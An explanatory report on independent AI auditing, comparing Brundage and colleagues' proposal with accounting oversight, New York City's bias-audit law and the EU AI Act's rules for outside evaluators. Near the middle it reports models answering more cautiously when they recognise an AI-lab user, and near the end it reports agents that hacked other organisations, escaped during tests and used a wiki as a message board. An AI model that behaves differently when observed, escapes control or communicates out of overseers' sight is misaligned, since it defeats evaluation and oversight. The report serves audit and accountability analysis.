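A higher level makes readers surer that a claim is true, but it can't make a weak claim strong. A company that blocks 51% of requests has blocked "most" of them. Even a 90% rate may offer little protection, because fraudsters can try again. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

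1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Auditors therefore need a stricter standard than the company's own wording. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and good industry practice as well as company policies, but acknowledge that the field has not yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria.

### Rules for the auditors

The proposal is meant to protect auditors from the influence of the companies they audit. It cites Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the aviation regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

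The main independence rules are:

- **Disclosed finances:** Lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit. Everyone else on the team discloses any shares, and the auditing firm keeps its audits strictly separate from any consulting.
- **Standard terms:** All contracts guarantee a minimum of access, independence and reporting, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.
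- **Cooling-off periods:** People wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the other way. Because experts are scarce, someone who recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor.
- **Payment:** The fee never depends on the result.

Under the last rule, an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least eleven of them to keep each below 10%. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so the auditor would have to work for nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients.

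The paper also lists other ways to fund audits: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The Gujarat experiment tested a central pool, but alongside other changes. The paper recommends none of these options, for lack of evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. It would also bar the audited company from paying for an AAL-3 audit.

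Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and fine them or refer them for enforcement. It could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. A government would give final approval to its standards. To prevent capture by one government or by industry, several governments could appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

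Setting up such a body would probably require new laws. The paper suggests that, until then, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for regular public reports on the quality of audits. These reports would be useful, but they could only embarrass bad auditors, not bar them from auditing as a regulator could.

### Two earlier views of the profession

Similar ideas appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT, when researchers were mostly concerned with systems that made decisions about people. In *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that the institutions behind them varied widely. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing depends on the institutions behind it, and also want protection for whistleblowers and meaningful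 rules to audit against.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied the auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations doing algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. The 2026 proposal has much in common with these recommendations.

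But Costanza-Chock and colleagues also wanted to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and to involve the people most likely to be harmed in the audit. Brundage and colleagues let auditors read users' complaints but rely mainly on experts. Relying on experts makes sense for questions such as whether a model can help build a weapon. It is less suitable for judging whether a chatbot treats disabled job applicants fairly, because the applicants may know about problems that the experts wouldn't think to test for.

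### What existing standards test

Companies can already get certified against standards for managing AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself, and correct problems. An outside certification body checks that the organisation does so.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It should make certificates more consistent, but it doesn't add any test of a company's models.

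A company can therefore hold a certificate while its model remains biased. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that shortlists job applicants. It decides to act on any gap of more than 10 percentage points between the recommendation rates for men and women. When tested on identical CVs, the chatbot recommends 48% of the men and 39% of the women. The gap is 9 points, so a manager accepts the risk, records the decision and schedules another test in six months. The certification auditor finds a policy, a test, a responsible manager and a review date, and concludes that the company has followed its procedures.

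The standard sets no maximum gap because it applies to every kind of organisation, from hospitals to game studios, and no single limit would suit them all. The certificate still has some value, because a company is unlikely to find bias if it never tests for it. But a customer who wants to know whether the chatbot is fair should ask for the test results.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance and doesn't lead to a certificate. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in 2024, applies the framework to twelve risks, including bias, privacy, environmental effects, false statements and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. An auditor could check how many of these actions a company has taken, but the profile sets no limit on acceptable bias.

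### Standards for reporting an audit

Other standards cover what auditors disclose. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues propose that each evaluation come with a short document stating six things: who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access.

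An audit card for the fraud test would show that the auditor spent three weeks on one version of the chatbot, that the company paid, and that the company could comment on the draft. Readers could then see why the 91% figure might not apply to the company's other products, but they couldn't tell from the card whether 91% was good enough.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has its own standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits fees that depend on the findings. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods.

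### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Auditors could also hold developers to their own safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so vague promises in them could also weaken regulation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could promise much more by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

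The scores for external audit were uneven:

| Company | Score | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | A third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of compliance with the whole framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside security tests and red-teaming |
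| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | General references to outside expertise or review |

All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Some promises had also weakened. In February 2025 xAI committed to external red-teaming of its safeguards, but in its framework as of August it said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications.

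Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic, for instance, scored zero on non-interference, yet in October 2026 it let METR publish a critical review unaltered. The study also raises the possibility that companies outside the frontier find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out, which may be true of G42, an Emirati company.

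Anthropic's limit to procedure is serious because a reviewer could confirm that the company wrote its risk report on time, collected comments from staff and got the chief executive's approval, without checking whether the report was right. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept this limit. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, says the annual review will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

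The new policy does add a separate review of the substance of Anthropic's risk report. Outside experts read an almost unredacted version and publish their opinion of the report's evidence and reasoning, and of the redactions in the public version. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. This comes close to the promise that no company had made in 2025.

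However, the policy requires such a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes can automate AI research to a high degree, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. One way to meet the first condition is for AI to have plausibly contributed a large part of a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's November estimate of a rough doubling on well-specified tasks is close to that threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

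Anthropic (2026) reduced this discretion in April. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, can now request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. The trust can also ask for a private review, so the public might not learn what the reviewers thought.

### How far the comparison with accountants holds

Brundage and colleagues draw more lessons from financial auditing than from any other field. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets and reach a conclusion that strangers rely on. But accountants have shared rules, such as what counts as revenue and how large an error must be to matter, and AI auditors have few equivalents. Two AI auditors could disagree about whether a request for "an urgent email from a bank" is a request for help with fraud, or whether a chatbot that answers with a warning has blocked the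 request. AI auditors also have no agreed rule about how much a model must change before it needs a new audit.

Even with shared definitions, financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public often expects more from them than auditors promise. The assurance levels could reduce such misunderstandings if readers learn what they mean. But a company could advertise that it had "passed an AAL-1 audit", and many customers would notice that it had passed and overlook the level.

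Liability is another difference between financial and AI auditing. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor whose carelessness cost them money, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. AI auditors are usually small, and a single claim could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, or that a company will sue over an honest report that lowers its share price. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. Legislators would find this balance hard to strike, because protecting auditors from lawsuits also weakens their reason to be careful.

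AI auditing most resembles financial auditing in the area where accounting has done worst, which is that the company usually pays its own auditor. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it could end up auditing work it had helped design. Later American reforms reduced these conflicts, but auditors still depended on their clients. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have since repeatedly complained that auditors pay too little attention to detail and treat the work as box-ticking. An oversight body for AI auditors might also find these problems without being able to fix them.

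### Are the methods ready?

Some critics think the field is too immature for anyone to certify a frontier model. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people.

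A harder problem is that models may behave differently with auditors. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer do. If a chatbot is also more cautious with auditors, the 91% in the fraud example could be too high, and a longer audit with the same kind of test wouldn't correct it.

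Chiodo's answer is to sample the model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. He says of the difficulty, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

Supporters of audits reply that standards won't mature unless people use them. Brundage and colleagues point to consumer products, where demand for testing eventually produced qualified laboratories, and argue that the first AI audits will influence what later laws can realistically require. They propose keeping the goals of audits fixed while letting auditors replace their methods as they learn. They also acknowledge that a sudden legal requirement could lead auditors to produce poor work.

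The reply is convincing for audits that report what the auditor did and found. An auditor can responsibly publish the result of a three-week fraud test and the conditions it was run under, even if better tests appear next year. The reply is less convincing for certificates, because people treat a certificate as a promise about future behaviour, and a company that has passed a weak test has a reason to oppose a stronger one.

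### Where social impacts fit

Schemes designed for severe risks can also leave out much of what earlier auditors cared about. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is broader than most, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and what it calls emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. But its examples don't include bias, energy use or the pay of data workers, and it deliberately excludes slow changes such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

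The authors checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every case except those without a frontier system or without very significant harm. This is weaker support than it seems, because an incident database tends to miss harm that no single event reveals. In hiring, for example, a woman who is rejected rarely learns that a man with the same CV was shortlisted.

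Brundage and colleagues say readers can accept their general approach but prefer a different list of risks. An auditor could examine the claim "our chatbot recommends men and women equally often" at any of the four levels, with the same access and rules of independence. At AAL-2, for example, the auditor could repeat the company's bias tests and check whether the company had published all the results.

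## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of certain software that screens job applicants, and makes some employers publish how often their software favours men over women. Most of this software scores or sorts applicants and doesn't generate text. The law is relevant to auditing generative AI because it was the first anywhere to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory, and outsiders have had more than three years to see how employers responded.

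### What an employer must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and a rule that the city adopted in 2023 set out the duty:

1. The employer works out whether it uses an "automated employment decision tool". This is software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to give applicants a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rule, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.
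2. An independent auditor tests the tool at least once a year. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using it, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. Nothing in the rule stops those companies from choosing and paying the auditor.
3. The auditor uses records of real applicants. Several employers may pool their records. An employer with too few records for a statistically meaningful audit may use test data instead, but must explain why and say where the data came from.
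4. The employer posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.
5. The employer tells applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

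The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance* explains that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but that the employer remains responsible.

### When a language model counts

A language model that rates CVs from 1 to 10 fits the technical part of the definition, because its training determined how much weight it gives to each part of a CV, and its rating is a score. Whether the law applies then depends on what the employer does with the rating. These examples apply the rule to invented employers:

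| How the employer uses the model | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone rated below 6 | Yes, because it relies on the rating alone |
| Gives the rating half the weight, and experience and a written test a quarter each | Yes, because the rating outweighs each other factor |
| Gives the rating, experience and the test a third each | No, because the rating doesn't outweigh the others |
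| Lets the rating reverse a recruiter's decision | Yes |
| Has the model transcribe interviews for a recruiter to read | No, because the rule excludes transcription |

The law is harder to apply to a model that summarises CVs. A neutral summary probably falls outside it, but one that ends with "strong candidate" contains a recommendation. The rule also has no provision on whether an employer needs a new audit when a vendor replaces the language model inside its product, which could happen several times a year.

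### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, and the demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If the software selected 5% of men and 3% of women, the gap would shrink to 0.02 but the impact ratio would still be 0.6.

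American regulators usually treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the software. In one of the city's own examples, a fictional employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, which carries no consequence under the rule. Other discrimination laws still apply, and Illinois has since prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

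The ratio doesn't cover disability or age, because the law requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio doesn't show whether the software can identify good workers, since software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group.

When a tool scores candidates, auditors use the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

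### Searching for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these audits. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and companies already known to have posted audits, and removed those far from New York. They randomly selected 391 employers from this list. In late 2023, 155 students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

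The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These low numbers don't necessarily show noncompliance, because Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding no audit or notice, and some of them are lawful. The right-hand column applies the rule to each reason.

| What the employer may have done | Has it broken the law? |
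|---|---|
| Used no such tool | No |
| Used one without knowing about the law | Yes |
| Used one but decided that the law didn't apply | That depends on how it weighs the results |
| Accepted that the law applied but not yet found an auditor | Yes, if it was already using the tool |
| Had the tool audited but kept the results private | Yes, if it was still using the tool |
| Sent its notices by email or post | No, though this doesn't excuse a missing audit |
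| Posted the documents where the students missed them | Possibly, because the rule requires a conspicuous place |

Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't calculate what share of covered employers they represent. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

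### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The gap between these results is smaller than it appears, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and an audit that covers every group reports 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

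Missing information makes the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Under this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, they found that 28% might be.

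Some audits revealed almost nothing about the software. One used invented applicants whose scores a computer program had assigned at random, so all groups would score alike on average, however biased the real tool was. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results, probably because the law lets employers pool their data. Readers can't tell how each company's own applicants fared. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark and the auditor lacked demographic data for most applicants.

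### How auditors get their data

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, helps explain these weaknesses. Many employers rent their hiring software, so the vendor holds much of the data, but the law places no duty on the vendor. One auditor described the vendor as the only "adversarial" party and had to press it hard for data. Others said confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access.

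Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or race. One assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed sex or ethnicity from names, which the city forbids. An auditor who wanted a good result could also have chosen favourable records. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

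The interviewees disagreed about whether auditors could advise clients on fixing problems and still be independent. Another department of the employer conducted some early audits, even though the rule bars auditors employed by the company.

### The state audits the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

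The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison shows that the agency missed faults in published work. It doesn't show how many other companies failed to publish a required audit.

The city agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

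The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because an agency that waits for complaints will see few violations if most callers can't reach it and applicants don't know how an employer weighs their scores.

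WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the agency gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division in 2026, and that its commissioner is known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither change alters the test for which tools the bias audit law covers.

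### When the employer decides whether the law applies

That test is the law's central weakness because it depends on facts inside the employer's hiring process, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt, and the city keeps no public register of audits. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Civil society groups had warned that the word "substantially" would let employers exempt themselves.

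Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could give evidence to a federal regulator or rejected applicants who want to sue. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

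The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is. Auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Their account isn't a measurement, but it's hard to reconcile with the collected audits, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that companies normally make the first judgement about whether a rule applies to them. This can even have good effects. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, and others may now rely less on scores. But somebody needs to be able to check the judgement, and New York City's law doesn't require employers to write down their reasons.

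Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. The employer in the earlier example that gives the model's rating a third of the weight would then need an audit. This definition would also require audits of some tools that barely influence hiring, and hiring platforms and software vendors had already complained that the law was too broad and burdensome. But outsiders could tell whether the law applied by checking what the software produces. Wright and colleagues also want employers to file their audits in a common register.

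## The European Union's rules for outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires third-party assessment for only a few categories of high-risk AI. Companies that sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, will usually be able to assess it themselves, whereas a New York employer that relies on such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias. Outside evaluators have a larger role under a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models and under the Digital Services Act, an older law on large online platforms.

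### Where self-assessment is enough

The AI Act classes most high-risk systems by what people use them for. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) has to show that it meets requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines who does the checking:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
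| Tools for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration, courts or critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies officially recognised European standards; otherwise an approved outside body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often an approved outside body |

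The vendor of a hiring tool checks its own quality controls and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The Act sets no maximum gap between men and women, so a vendor selling the hypothetical chatbot described earlier would decide for itself whether the 9-point gap was acceptable. Regulators could examine the tool later, but no outsider would have to see the test results before the sale.

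As in New York, the company also initially decides whether the rules apply. A tool in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Tools that profile people never qualify for this exemption. A vendor that claims it must document its reasons, which New York doesn't require of employers.

These requirements don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

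### Duties for the most advanced models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate requirements. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A computer that performs a billion billion calculations a second would need nearly four months to do this.

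Article 55 mainly requires developers of these models to evaluate them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security threats. The article lets developers use their own staff for the testing.

The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

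Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They could argue that tests by their own staff are enough, but they would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### When the Code calls for an outsider

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. Companies must complete the full assessment before a model goes on the market, and again after certain major changes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reproduces the chapter's text on its website.

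The chapter has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A flagship model that is much more capable than its predecessor shouldn't qualify.

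However, a reference model can be one already on the market when the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip an outside evaluation by comparing its new model with one that no outsider had evaluated.

The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could use this exception often. They have to justify either exception to the AI Office, which gives them some reason not to abuse it.

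### Who qualifies as independent

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. Anyone who needs confidential information must agree to protect it. The chapter suggests that a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' experience can indicate that a testing team has the right expertise. No official body accredits evaluators, so the developer chooses one and explains its choice to the AI Office.

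The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. This second condition resembles Bogen's test of who controls the assessment, but the financial condition is harder to apply. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer would clearly fail it. One that charges the developer a small fee might pass, because the chapter sets no percentage limit like those in other professions. METR takes no fee but has accepted free use of models, and it would fail if it depended on that use.

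The AI Office has been working with experts on more detailed requirements for independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission.

### What evaluators should be able to see

Outside evaluators should get the same standard of access as the developer's own testing team. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about the training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and engineering support. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission, which helps stop developers from tuning a model to the test.

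The words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement, as Charnock and colleagues complained. A company could say that black-box access is enough to test for a particular risk, and the evaluator would have no clear rule to cite in reply. The chapter is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. By comparison, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

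By the time of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. The report describes outside evaluators' access and includes any of their reports that confidentiality agreements allow the developer to share. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore check redacted claims that readers of METR's public reports have to take on trust.

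### A narrow safe harbor after release

Developers must also give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who avoid deliberate harm, respect users' data and follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The proposal by Longpre and colleagues usually allows 90 days.

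Like that proposal, the Code protects testers from lawsuits and account bans. But it covers only systemic risks, and each company publishes its own criteria for selecting evaluators. A freelance artist such as Reid Southen, whose research concerned copyright, would probably get no protection.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Developers have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Enforcement for models already on the market in August 2025 begins in August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Omnibus delay to the high-risk rules doesn't directly affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

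The AI Office can request information, examine a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies also risk fines for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before the Commission orders changes, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that then become binding.

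The Office can examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when a company's documents are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. A regulation on how to select them and give them access took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS reported that an earlier draft of the regulation allowed the Commission to demand source code and model weights. That would be much more access than most outsiders have had.

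The Office may lack the staff to use this power often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years.

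### The first inquiries

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, most of which were not already talking to the Office, according to Cornelißen. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

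On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on an incident in which the company's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline for reporting it is five days. The Code also requires a root cause analysis, but the developer can do this itself, without the independent investigators that METR has called for.

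In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their agents hacked other organisations, and that the Office had considered the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

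The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and can't remove an exemption in the law. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved had already been released in some form. Even if the lawyers are right, the Office could still ask whether a company properly evaluated a model that it later put on sale.

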